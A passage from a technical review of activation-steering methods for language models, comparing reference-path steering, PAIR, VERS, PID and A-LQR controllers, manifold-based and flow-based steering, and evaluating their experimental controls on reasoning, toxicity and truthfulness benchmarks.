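Sun and colleagues do not report testing a fixed vector at the same strength and the same moments as the reference-path method. They applied their fixed vectors only once, just before the answer, in five layers simultaneously. The reference-path method therefore differs from the fixed vectors in direction, strength, timing and number of pushes, and any of these could explain its larger gains.

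A fair comparison would keep the timing and size of each push but replace the directions with one average direction. A second comparison would use random directions, and a third would push towards the reference point for the wrong step. If the average direction worked as well, the path would be useful only for deciding when and how hard to push. If pushing towards the wrong step worked as well, the order of the points would not matter.

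*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026) did compare a triggered correction with fixed directions, using the same chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each selected attention head, the method stores a few directions along which incorrect solutions differ from correct ones, and one average over correct solutions rather than a separate target for each step. When the head's output moves too far along those directions, the method removes some or all of that deviation.

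On MATH-500, accuracy was 47.8% without steering, 49.8% and 50.6% with two fixed methods, and 53.0% with the triggered correction. However, 53.0% was the best of six settings tested on the same 500 problems, and four of the six gave 49.2% to 50.2%. The figures for the fixed methods were also the best of several settings.

On GSM8K, the triggered method scored 86.7%, compared with 86.0% without steering. On MATH-500 with a Gemma 4 model, it solved one more problem than one of the fixed methods (64.8% versus 64.6%). Li and colleagues did not match the timing or strength of the interventions, so it is unclear whether responding to the model's state helped.

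### Controlling the length of reasoning

The vector that Sun and colleagues used to delay the final answer also controls length. Subtracting it prolongs the reasoning and adding it shortens the reasoning. Up to a strength of 0.4, accuracy changed by about one point. Above about 0.8, the model repeated steps without making progress, so longer text at that strength is not a sign of more reasoning.

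Other fixed vectors have similar effects. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) adds one at every token, which shortens reasoning with one sign and lengthens it with the other. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that when models read the question, they already set the directions that control reasoning length. This may explain why controlling length doesn't require following the solution.

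*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) includes the random-vector control that the reference-path experiment lacks. The method uses one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild an activation from a description. Vitenko took 35 places in a single solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, and edited each description to predict an ordinary next step. Vitenko averaged the resulting changes in the rebuilt activations to get one fixed direction, then added it during reasoning at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, scaled to the length of the current activation.

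On GSM8K, this cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. On MATH-500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.05 points. Adding random vectors of the same strength at the same moments never shortened the reasoning on average, and made it 5% to 8% longer on MATH-500. The savings therefore depend on the vector's direction and can't be explained by interrupting the model at paragraph breaks. A prompt asking for concise solutions was nearly as effective on GSM8K, cutting tokens by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy.

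Strong steering again caused loops. When Vitenko reversed the direction at full strength, 55% of answers ran to the token limit. In a 235-billion-parameter model, 39% of answers ran to the limit under steering towards shorter reasoning at a third above the usual steering strength for that model.

These results count against the path claim for length, since adding a fixed vector at preset moments is enough to shorten a solution. But the vector doesn't distinguish necessary checks from useless ones. On 128 competition problems, it reduced token use by only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 points.

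Vitenko tried to fix this with a classifier that predicted whether the model was about to make a check that would correct its answer. Its AUC was 0.84, close to that of Sun and colleagues' error classifier. The method skipped steering at paragraph breaks where the classifier predicted such a check, and a control skipped the same share of breaks at random. The classifier preserved no more accuracy than random skipping and saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%). Only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, so most of the classifier's positive predictions were probably false. A good AUC is therefore not enough to make state-dependent timing useful.

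### Reference paths without an agreed answer

Building a reference path requires a way to decide which solutions are correct, such as an answer key in school mathematics. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method "may break down when correctness is underspecified", as it often is in safety work.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They used the same instructions and scored eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.087 and 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. They disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

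In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent but incompatible reasons for their ratings. One approach put immediate safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and a third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that erases the approaches behind them.

Averaging activations would have a similar problem. Suppose one kind of acceptable reply passes through (4, 5) and another passes through (4, −5). The reference point is their average, (4, 0). Both kinds lie 5 units from it, so with a threshold of 3 the method would push every acceptable reply towards a point that no acceptable reply occupies. The same could happen when a mathematics problem has two good solution methods.

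Researchers could keep several reference paths and hold a solution to the nearest one. Zhang and colleagues already choose steering vectors by the nearest region of activations instead of by step number. That approach would also suit conversations, which have no numbered steps, but someone would still have to decide which paths are acceptable.

The benefit of better labels depends on why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes labelling mistakes, ambiguity in the policy and differences in values. Careful checking can remove the mistakes and a clearer policy can reduce the ambiguity, but when people's values differ, a reference path would impose one side's choice.

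Setting a limit requires less agreement than choosing a reference path. The psychiatrists might all reject a reply that encourages self-harm while disagreeing about the best reply. A method like Lu and colleagues' activation capping could then intervene only when the model approaches the rejected region. For some requests, people also agree on the right response, such as refusing to help build a weapon. A reference path would be possible for those requests, but Arditi and colleagues could already make chat models refuse by adding a single fixed direction.

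## Comparing good and bad solutions to the same question

A classifier that predicts from activations whether a solution will be correct may only be detecting how hard the question is. Steering along the classifier's direction would then push activations towards those of easier questions, but that gives no reason to expect a better solution. Zhenghao He, Guangzhi Xiong and colleagues raise this objection in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* and propose PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning), which instead learns steering directions by comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same question.

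### How difficulty can look like correctness

Suppose a model solves an easy question in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard one in 1 of 10. A classifier scores every solution to the easy question 1 and every solution to the hard one 0, so its scores depend only on the question. There are 100 ways to pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. The classifier ranks 81 pairs correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties on 18. With ties counted as half, its AUC is 0.90. If only solutions to the same question are paired, every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

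Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

AUC(all pairs) = p · AUC(same question) + (1 − p) · AUC(different questions)

where p is the share of pairs that come from the same question, 0.18 in the example. If a study collects only one solution per question, p is zero. Even a very high AUC then can't show, on its own, that the classifier detects anything about the particular attempt.

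To measure the problem, He and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on activations from 15% of the way through each solution. When they compared only solutions to the same question, the average AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on GSM8K, from 0.66 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.72 to 0.52 on a logic task from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on GSM8K, where its AUC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

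In a related test on GSM8K, they cut solutions short and made the model answer immediately. When they cut near the beginning, almost none of these answers were right, but a classifier could already predict well whether the model would eventually succeed. The classifier was probably predicting from the question, since the model had not yet worked out an answer.

Bulut found the same thing independently. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score uses nothing from the solution itself, and its AUC was 0.873. Sun and colleagues' error classifier peaked at 0.87, though on a different model and different problems.

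Bulut then reproduced a published result in which a classifier predicts success from the first four tokens of reasoning. The classifier's AUC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496 within the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect solutions to compare. On three of those problems, classifiers fitted to each problem alone had AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92. For two of the three, the successful solutions were four to six times as long as the failed ones, so these classifiers probably detected the model skipping its reasoning.

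The objection is weaker late in a solution. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, activations just before the answer gave a same-question AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.56 at the 15% mark. By then the activations contain information about the attempt, although much of it may be the answer the model is about to give.

A signal that reflects the attempt itself may still be useless for steering. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an error classifier on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the classifier reached an AUC of about 0.95 across questions. On 18 problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, the incorrect ones scored 0.55 standard deviations higher for error. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal variance, this gap corresponds to a same-question AUC of about 0.65. Removing the error direction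 during generation raised accuracy by at most 3 points in this model and 4 points in a 7-billion-parameter one, and the strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points.

### How PAIR works

PAIR first divides each solution into steps. The activation for a step is the average over the four tokens before the next step begins.

The method then aligns solutions of different lengths, because the third step may be the last in one solution and an early calculation in another. If K is the most common number of steps in the training solutions and L is the number of steps in this solution, step j belongs to phase

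b = 1 + round[(j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1)]

With K = 5, the steps of a three-step solution fall in phases 1, 3 and 5, and the steps of an eight-step solution fall in phases 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5.

For each phase, PAIR trains a linear score

s_b(h) = w_b · φ_b(h) + β_b

where φ_b standardises the activation and reduces it to at most 128 numbers. Training minimises

−Σ log σ[s_b(h⁺) − s_b(h⁻)]

plus a penalty on large weights. Here h⁺ and h⁻ come from a correct and an incorrect solution to the same question, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the correct solution scores one unit higher, the pair adds 0.31 to the total. If it scores one unit lower, the pair adds 1.31.

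Subtracting the scores cancels whatever the two activations share, including any common component d for the question, so the training can't use it to tell the solutions apart.

To steer, PAIR converts w_b back into a direction u_b in the original activation space, with length 1, and applies

h' = h + αu_b, where α = min{c, g · max[τ_b − s_b(h), 0]}

The threshold τ_b is the 25th percentile of scores among correct training solutions, g controls how quickly the push grows as the score falls below τ_b, and c is the maximum push. On GSM8K, both g and c were 5. If τ_b were 1, a score of 0.6 would produce a push of 2, a score of −1 would produce the maximum of 5, and a score of 1.3 would produce no push. This is closed-loop steering, but it is not very selective, because a quarter of the correct training activations in each phase score below the threshold.

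A solution's relative phase also depends on its total number of steps, which is unknown until the model finishes writing. The paper doesn't explain how the steering schedule estimates this number.

The scores can also select the best of several finished solutions. With the Llama chat model, PAIR picked a correct solution out of 32 for 87.3% of GSM8K questions, compared with 83.3% for a classifier that uses the activations just before the answer. The comparison omits majority voting, which needs no classifier. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model, majority voting over 12 solutions was 75% accurate, and selection by their classifier was 62% accurate.

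### The steering results

He and colleagues steered only the Llama chat model. They compared pushing in a single phase with the full method, which can push in every phase. The table converts their percentages into numbers of questions, with accuracy in brackets.

| Steering | GSM8K: corrected, spoiled | MATH-500: corrected, spoiled | BBH: corrected, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (79.3%) | (42.0%) | (74.6%) |
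| Phase 1 only | 10, 4 (83.3%) | 11, 3 (47.3%) | 11, 10 (76.0%) |
| Phase 2 only | 8, 3 (82.6%) | 6, 2 (44.7%) | 1, 4 (70.6%) |
| Phase 3 only | 1, 0 (80.0%) | 2, 2 (42.0%) | 7, 11 (69.3%) |
| Phase 4 only | 0, 0 (79.3%) | 1, 0 (42.7%) | 2, 1 (76.0%) |
| Phase 5 only | 0, 0 (79.3%) | 0, 0 (42.0%) | 0, 2 (72.0%) |
| Every phase | 12, 4 (84.6%) | 11, 3 (47.3%) | 11, 10 (76.0%) |

The smallest test sets that fit all these figures have 150 questions for GSM8K, 150 for MATH-500 and 75 for BBH. The MATH-500 and BBH sizes match the appendix, which sets aside 30% of the questions for testing. For GSM8K, the appendix gives 500 test questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 500 rounds to 79.3%, so the steering experiment must have used a different number of questions.

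If there were 150 GSM8K questions, the full method solved 127 and the first phase alone solved 125. Two extra corrections are no evidence that the later pushes help, because two differences would both favor the same version half the time by chance. On MATH-500 and BBH, the two versions corrected the same number of wrong answers and spoiled the same number of right ones.

The full method may have rarely pushed after the first phase. On BBH, pushing in phase 3 alone changed 18 answers, so if the full method had also pushed often in phase 3, some of its results would probably have differed from those of phase 1 alone. Perhaps the first push usually raised the later scores above their thresholds. The paper doesn't report how often each phase triggered a push, which would settle this.

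The benefit over no steering is also uncertain. If each changed answer were equally likely to improve or worsen, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about once in 13 trials, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 3 about once in 17. On BBH, steering changed 21 of 75 answers for a net gain of one.

He et al. describe the steering results as causal evidence that the directions capture information about solution quality. The pushes did change answers, but any sufficiently strong push might do the same. The experiment didn't compare them with a random direction of the same size or a fixed vector applied with the same timing, so it can't show whether the same-question comparisons, the phases or the threshold produced the gains.

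According to the appendix, the pushes are applied in the model's final layer, where they can affect the rest of the solution only by changing the next token. Any benefit from PAIR must therefore come from changes to the generated text, in line with the mediation claim.

### Why late activations are easier to read and early ones easier to change

PAIR's scores generally separate correct from incorrect solutions best in the last phases, where pushing had the least effect on the two mathematics benchmarks. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a solution has five steps, each with a 5% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer. A perfect classifier detects every mistake made so far, and a push halves the chance of a mistake for the rest of the solution. Without a push, accuracy is 77.4%.

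| Moment | Classifier's AUC | Accuracy after a push at this moment |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0.50 | 88.1% |
| Before step 2 | 0.61 | 85.9% |
| Before step 3 | 0.72 | 83.6% |
| Before step 4 | 0.82 | 81.5% |
| Before step 5 | 0.91 | 79.4% |

The classifier becomes more accurate later in a solution because more of the mistakes have already happened. This also leaves fewer mistakes for steering to prevent, so steering when the classifier is most accurate is a poor choice unless it can also repair earlier mistakes.

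Early changes also mattered more in other experiments. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a substantial drop in final accuracy when a small error replaces a correct first step. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 33.5% of early errors carried through to the answer, compared with 22.5% of late ones. Position explains only part of this difference. Among cases with three or four steps left, the rates were similar, at 29.4% for early errors and 30.6% for late ones, and the paper attributes more of the variation to task difficulty than to position.

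*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the random control that PAIR lacks. The researchers told the Llama chat model to answer GSM8K questions without explanation, then steered it along one sparse autoencoder feature at the first token only. Accuracy was 73.3%, compared with an average of 26.1% for randomly chosen features. In the paper's example, the most likely first token changed from a number or symbol to "Let", the start of a worked solution. The effect was much weaker when they steered later.

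The steering made the model reason in writing, which is a different effect from correcting a solution. The feature's activity did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Timing also matters here because some direct answers end after about three tokens.

Steering late in a solution can still change how long a model reasons. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models. In 84% to 89% of solutions, the model proposed only one distinct answer, though it usually repeated that answer several times before stopping. The researchers computed the difference in means between activations where the model reported high and low confidence, then steered along that direction continuously from a point where the model had already proposed an answer. Steering towards confidence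 shortened the rest of the response by about 1,300 tokens, and steering away from it lengthened the rest by about 2,500. Accuracy barely changed either way, which fits the finding that the models usually propose only one distinct answer.

Long reasoning can also fail late. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, took incorrect solutions to hard mathematics problems from two Qwen3 models and restarted the reasoning from many points to find the step after which the estimated chance of success never again exceeded 10%. More than half of the incorrect solutions had no such step, because success was already that unlikely before the reasoning began. In the rest, the step tended to come late.

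That finding gives only limited support to late intervention. The chance of success was usually low even just before the decisive step, so preventing that step would often help little. None of the individual classifiers tested located the step better than a rule based only on the solution's length, so a method that intervenes only at the decisive step would have no reliable way to detect it.

### More frequent steering in ChainSearch

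PAIR does not show whether pushes throughout a solution would help if they really occurred. Nwadike and colleagues tested repeated pushes in ChainSearch, where a program can check after every move whether the model is still on course. Each puzzle gives six numbers and a target, which the model tries to reach by combining the numbers with arithmetic. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model might multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, write a marker to go back, then multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The small model trained for this task solved 71% of the test puzzles.

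The researchers compared three steering schedules on 512 test problems. The first steered once, before the first calculation. The second steered before every calculation, and the third also steered after every calculation and every return to an earlier state. Steering more often changed more answers but didn't consistently improve them, and the third schedule turned the most correct answers into wrong ones. Steering didn't reliably keep the target reachable either.

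These pushes were repeated but open loop, since nothing checked whether a solution had gone wrong before each push. The result is evidence against the idea that more steering is better, but it doesn't test steering that measures and corrects errors.

The directions may also have been poor. The classifier directions and differences in means came from comparing solutions to different puzzles, so some may partly encode puzzle difficulty, a problem PAIR avoids. The optimised vectors were trained with the model's original reasoning text held fixed. This rewarded them for producing the right answer after that text, even if the text led to a different answer, rather than for improving the reasoning. The steering strengths are also uncertain, because validation used only 16 problems per setting.

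### Whether repeated correction is needed

If the path claim is right, the effect of a single push should fade unless further corrections follow. On GSM8K, pushing in the first phase alone gave a net gain of six questions, compared with eight for the full method. On MATH-500, both gave a net gain of eight. In these solutions, most of the benefit of a push at the start lasted until the answer. If the full method rarely pushed again, then by its own scores most solutions needed no further correction.

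The first-phase push still isn't a fixed vector, because its strength depended on the score. Testing whether that dependence helps would require applying the same direction at a constant strength, both to every question and to an equally large random selection.

The evidence against the path claim comes only from short solutions. The steered model's solutions averaged about 240 tokens on GSM8K and 400 on MATH-500. A reasoning model that writes many thousands of tokens has far more opportunity to drift after an early push, or to correct a mistake. He and colleagues also tested their classifiers on a distilled reasoning model but did not report steering it.

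## Feedback controllers and curved paths through activation space

PAIR and the reference-path method correct a solution between reasoning steps. Other methods make several corrections while the model computes a single token, treating its layers as successive time steps. Still others work at one layer and move the activation along a curve instead of a straight line.

### How a push grows from layer to layer

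A push at one layer passes through every later layer, and each can enlarge, shrink or rotate it. Suppose an activation is a single number, each layer doubles any deviation from the activation's usual value, and a researcher wants a deviation of 1 after three pushes at successive layers.

| Method | Pushes | Deviation after each push |
|---|---|---|
| Same push every time | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 7 |
| Feedback aimed at 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 |
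| Plan for the last layer only | 0.19, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.48, 1 |

The identical pushes overshoot because the first has doubled to 2 by the time the second arrives. A feedback controller measures that 2 and subtracts the difference from the target of 1. A researcher who knows about the doubling can also plan the pushes in advance so that the doubling produces most of the change. The planned pushes add up to a third, while each of the other methods uses three pushes of size 1.

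A plan without feedback can't correct for unexpected changes. If something else adds 0.5 to the deviation at the second layer, the planned pushes end at 2 instead of 1, whereas feedback removes the extra 0.5 at the next layer. The two methods below use ideas from control engineering to address these problems.

### PID steering

In October 2025 Nguyen and colleagues applied the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industry, to the layers of a language model. Their error signal r(k) is the difference in means at layer k, and the vector they add there is

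u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The first term responds to the error at the current layer, the second to the sum of the errors at earlier layers, and the third to the change since the previous layer. The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set the strengths of the three terms.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that common steering methods are proportional controllers, because they use only the first term, and so leave a lasting error. Suppose each layer passes the error on unchanged and adds 1, while the controller removes half of the error it receives. The error settles at 2, where the half removed equals the 1 added. Removing 80% instead leaves an error of 1.25. The second term removes this lasting error because its sum keeps changing as long as any error remains, until the push cancels the disturbance. It can also carry the activation past the target, and the third term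 dampens that overshoot.

They illustrated this on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers and on Qwen2.5-3B. With the proportional controller, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the second term removed this remaining error after a large overshoot, and adding the third reduced the overshoot. However, they plotted the dot product of each layer's error with the initial error, which misses any error perpendicular to the initial one. Lasting error also describes behaviour over many layers, and most language models have only a few dozen.

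On prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, PID steering cut the share of toxic outputs from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama 3 8B and from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma 2 2B. The closest competing method, which recomputes the difference in means at each layer after steering the layers below, reached 1.21% and 0.68%. The differences between the two methods' results are at most about one standard deviation between runs.

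Skifstad and colleagues object that PID steering is in effect open loop. This objection also applies to the theory behind PID steering, which concerns the average error across prompts rather than the error on a particular prompt. Suppose two prompts have errors of 1 and 5. Subtracting the average, 3, leaves errors of −2 and 2, so the average error is now zero but neither prompt has reached its target. When the model runs, PID steering adds one fixed vector per layer, so it is better understood as an improved way of computing fixed vectors.

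### A-LQR

The method that Skifstad and colleagues published in April 2026 measures the activation while the model runs. They call it A-LQR, after the linear quadratic regulator, a classical way to choose pushes when the system is roughly linear. It works as follows:

1. Compute the difference in means at every layer k. Call its length μ_k and its direction, scaled to length 1, v_k.
2. Set a target feature strength β*_k = λμ_k, where λ is a strength chosen by the researcher.
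3. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the average activation for examples of the desired behaviour.
4. From the Jacobians, compute a matrix K_k for each layer that balances the remaining deviations against the size of the pushes, taking all later layers into account.
5. On a new prompt, measure the feature strength v_k · h_k of the last token at each layer and add

u_k = (β*_k − v_k · h_k) K_k v_k

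For a single layer that doubles a deviation δ, the balance in the fourth step amounts to choosing the push u that minimises

(2δ + u)² + Ru²

where R is the price of pushing. The solution is u = −2δ/(1 + R). If δ = 1 and pushing is free, the controller pushes by −2 and removes the deviation completely. With R = 1 it pushes by −1 and leaves a deviation of 1.

The matrix K_k can also change the push's direction. If v_k = (1, 0), K_k v_k = (0.5, 0.2), the target is 5 and the measured strength is 3, the push is 2 × (0.5, 0.2) = (1, 0.4). Its second entry doesn't change the feature strength at this layer, but may change it at later layers. In the recurrent networks, too, the best direction for a push was not always the direction that stored the quantity.

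A-LQR computes K_k and v_k in advance, so at a given layer it always pushes along the same line, and only the size and sign of the push depend on the current activation. Its control law has no integral term, so by the argument of Nguyen and colleagues, a persistent disturbance would leave it with a lasting error as well.

### Whether the layers are linear enough

Computing Jacobians for every prompt would be slow, so A-LQR reuses one set. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar for different inputs. Skifstad and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B by computing 50 Jacobians per layer and comparing their dominant directions, using random matrices as a baseline for chance agreement. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the similarity for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same topic, it was about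 0.5 in the middle layers.

This is reasonable support for reusing the Jacobians, though they agree least in the middle layers, where researchers often apply steering vectors. Feedback makes up for some of the mismatch, because the controller measures the activation again at the next layer. Skifstad and colleagues derived an upper bound on the tracking error and found that ten steered runs stayed below it. They estimated the bound's constants from the largest errors in sampled runs, so similar runs were likely to satisfy the bound.

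### Toxicity and truthfulness

The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations over five runs of 1,000 prompts, and the TruthfulQA score, which is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Activation addition is the fixed-vector method of Turner and colleagues. ODESteer is an earlier method that moves the activation in several small steps. For the "Live PID" baseline, Skifstad and colleagues gave a PID controller the same targets and live measurements as A-LQR.

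| Method | Toxic, Gemma 2 2B | Toxic, Llama 3 8B | Toxic, Qwen2.5 14B | Truthful, Gemma 2 2B | Truthful, Llama 3 8B | Truthful, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 | 5.14 | 3.26 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| Activation addition | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 55.9 |
| PID steering | 0.86 | 0.70 | 3.52 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| ODESteer | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 71.6 |
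| Live PID | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 58.3 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| A-LQR | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 76.3 |

A-LQR has the best score in every column. The paper describes the method's reduction in toxicity as about 30-fold to over 50-fold, but its main table shows reductions of 17-fold to 43-fold across four models, including Qwen2.5 32B.

The comparison with live PID is the most informative because both methods measure the activation and aim for the same target, but only A-LQR uses the Jacobians. On Llama 3 8B, 33 of 5,000 continuations were toxic with live PID and 6 with A-LQR, which suggests that accounting for later layers helps.

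The value of live measurement is less clear. Live PID reduced toxicity only slightly more than the precomputed version on two of the three models, but much more on Qwen2.5 14B. The truthfulness scores don't resolve the question, because the paper reports identical figures for PID steering on Gemma and Llama, including the standard deviations, which is probably a copying error. A useful control would add the vector K_k v_k at a constant strength. If that worked as well as A-LQR, the benefit would come from a better fixed direction and not from feedback.

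The methods also differ in their side effects. On Qwen2.5 14B, activation addition's count of toxic continuations was within two of A-LQR's, but activation addition lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 79.4% to 61.2%, while A-LQR kept it at 78.5%. A-LQR reduced MMLU accuracy more when steering for truthfulness, by about 7 points on the two larger Qwen models.

### Straight and curved paths between weekdays

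A-LQR still assumes that a straight direction represents the feature at each layer. Wurgaft and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, question that assumption. In their weekday task, the model counts forward from a given day. They took layer 28 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, reduced them to 64 dimensions, averaged those with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop because when the model answers "Monday", it gives "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more probability than "Thursday".

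The straight path made probability jump between days instead of passing through them in order. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also reports that the model predicts some tokens on that path that are not days of the week.

The table covers this task and three others. The correlations measure how well distances between activations match distances along the curve of outputs. The last two columns give the average distance of the steered outputs from the model's natural outputs, so lower is better.

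| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Distance from natural outputs, curved path | Distance from natural outputs, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The weekday correlations are weaker evidence than the steering results. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a perfect circle, straight-line distances between them would still correlate at about 0.99 with distances around the circle, so this measure barely detects simple curvature. The real loop must be less regular than a circle.

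Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backward from the outputs, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve without requiring the activations to lie on the fitted activation curve. The resulting paths resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did (R² = 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). In a small network that predicts video frames of a car on a hill, a straight path between two positions produced blurred cars, while a curved one moved the car smoothly.

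Both paths in the weekday task begin and end at the same two averages, so steering all the way to Friday gives the same result on either. The curve matters when steering stops partway, and it should also matter when the same vector is added at different starting points. Suppose spring, summer, autumn and winter lie on a circle at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The vector from spring to summer is (−1, 1). Adding it to autumn gives (−2, 1), which is outside the circle and far from winter. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test this ordinary kind of steering, because they replaced each activation with a point on the path instead of adding a vector to it.

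### AxBench and the prompting baseline

Weekdays have a known order, but most things people want to steer do not. For these, *AxBench* (2025) is a common test. It uses hundreds of concepts taken from sparse autoencoder features. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

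3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is low if any one rating is low. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a single 0 gives 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question.

In AxBench's evaluation on Gemma 2 2B, prompting scored 0.731, the difference in means 0.178 and autoencoder features 0.151. Poor feature selection caused some of this gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the autoencoder scores on Gemma 2 9B by selecting features according to their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that autoencoder features can outperform simple baselines when each feature is used at its own best strength.

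### FLAS

FLAS (flow-based activation steering), published by Jin and colleagues in May 2026, replaces the steering vector with a trained network. The network takes the current activation h, a time t and a written description c of the concept, and returns a velocity, the direction and speed in which to move the activation. FLAS then takes N small steps:

h(next) = h + (T/N) · velocity(h, t, c)

The total time T sets the steering strength. If the velocity were always the same vector v, the steps would add up to Tv, which is fixed steering. Because the velocity can change with h and t, the path can bend, and different tokens can get different displacements.

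Jin and colleagues trained the network on about 16,000 concepts and applied it at layer 20 with three steps. On concepts not seen in training, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On Gemma 2 9B, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091, a difference too small to show that FLAS is better. The 2B score is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction. The prompting scores come from earlier work whose list of unseen concepts was not public, so the methods were probably scored on different concepts.

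On the smaller model, FLAS scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and more steps did not raise the score further. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in a different direction from the late ones. The displacements at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas fixed steering would give 1.

These results suggest that a good displacement depends on the activation in a complicated way. They provide less evidence about whether the path needs to bend. FLAS passes only the final activation to layer 21, so the language model never computes anything from the points in between. The extra steps give the trained network more ways to compute an endpoint, but a different network might reach an equally good one in a single step.

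### One direction with a variable strength

A much simpler method also beat prompting on both models. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how a successful prompt changes a model's activations and found that it changes some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They then trained steering to imitate those changes, using one direction z per layer and a strength that depends on the activation:

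h' = h + α · max(w · h + b, 0) · z

The vector w and the number b are learned. A token receives no push if its value of w · h + b is negative.

They also trained fixed vectors the same way, which separates the benefit of variable strength from the benefit of better training. The table gives AxBench scores for concepts the methods were trained on.

| Method | Strength or direction depends on the activation | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
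|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | No | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained to imitate prompting, one layer | No | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Trained to imitate prompting, one layer | Yes | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained to imitate prompting, all layers | No | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Trained to imitate prompting, all layers | Yes | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS, one layer | Yes | 1.025 | 1.185 |
| Prompting | – | 0.731 | 1.075 |

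On the 9B model, better training nearly tripled the score of a fixed vector at one layer, and letting its strength vary added nothing. Steering all layers raised scores on both models, and fixed vectors then outscored prompting on the 2B model and came close to it on the 9B model. Letting their strength vary added another 0.07 to 0.09. The difference in means therefore scored low more because of how researchers computed the vector and where they applied it than because fixed vectors are limited.

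Heyman and Vandeputte found a similar result for personality traits, including sycophancy, when they compared the methods at equal coherence on Llama 3.2 3B. At one layer, the variable strength raised the trait score from 79.3 to 91.1 out of 100. At all layers, the fixed version scored 98.9 and the variable version scored 98.6.

Their measurements suggest a possible reason. Adding a fixed vector at one layer initially moved the activations further from those of a prompted model than they were without steering, but they moved closer over the following layers. The later layers apparently redistribute a change that starts in the wrong places, so propagation can help fixed-vector steering as well as hinder it.

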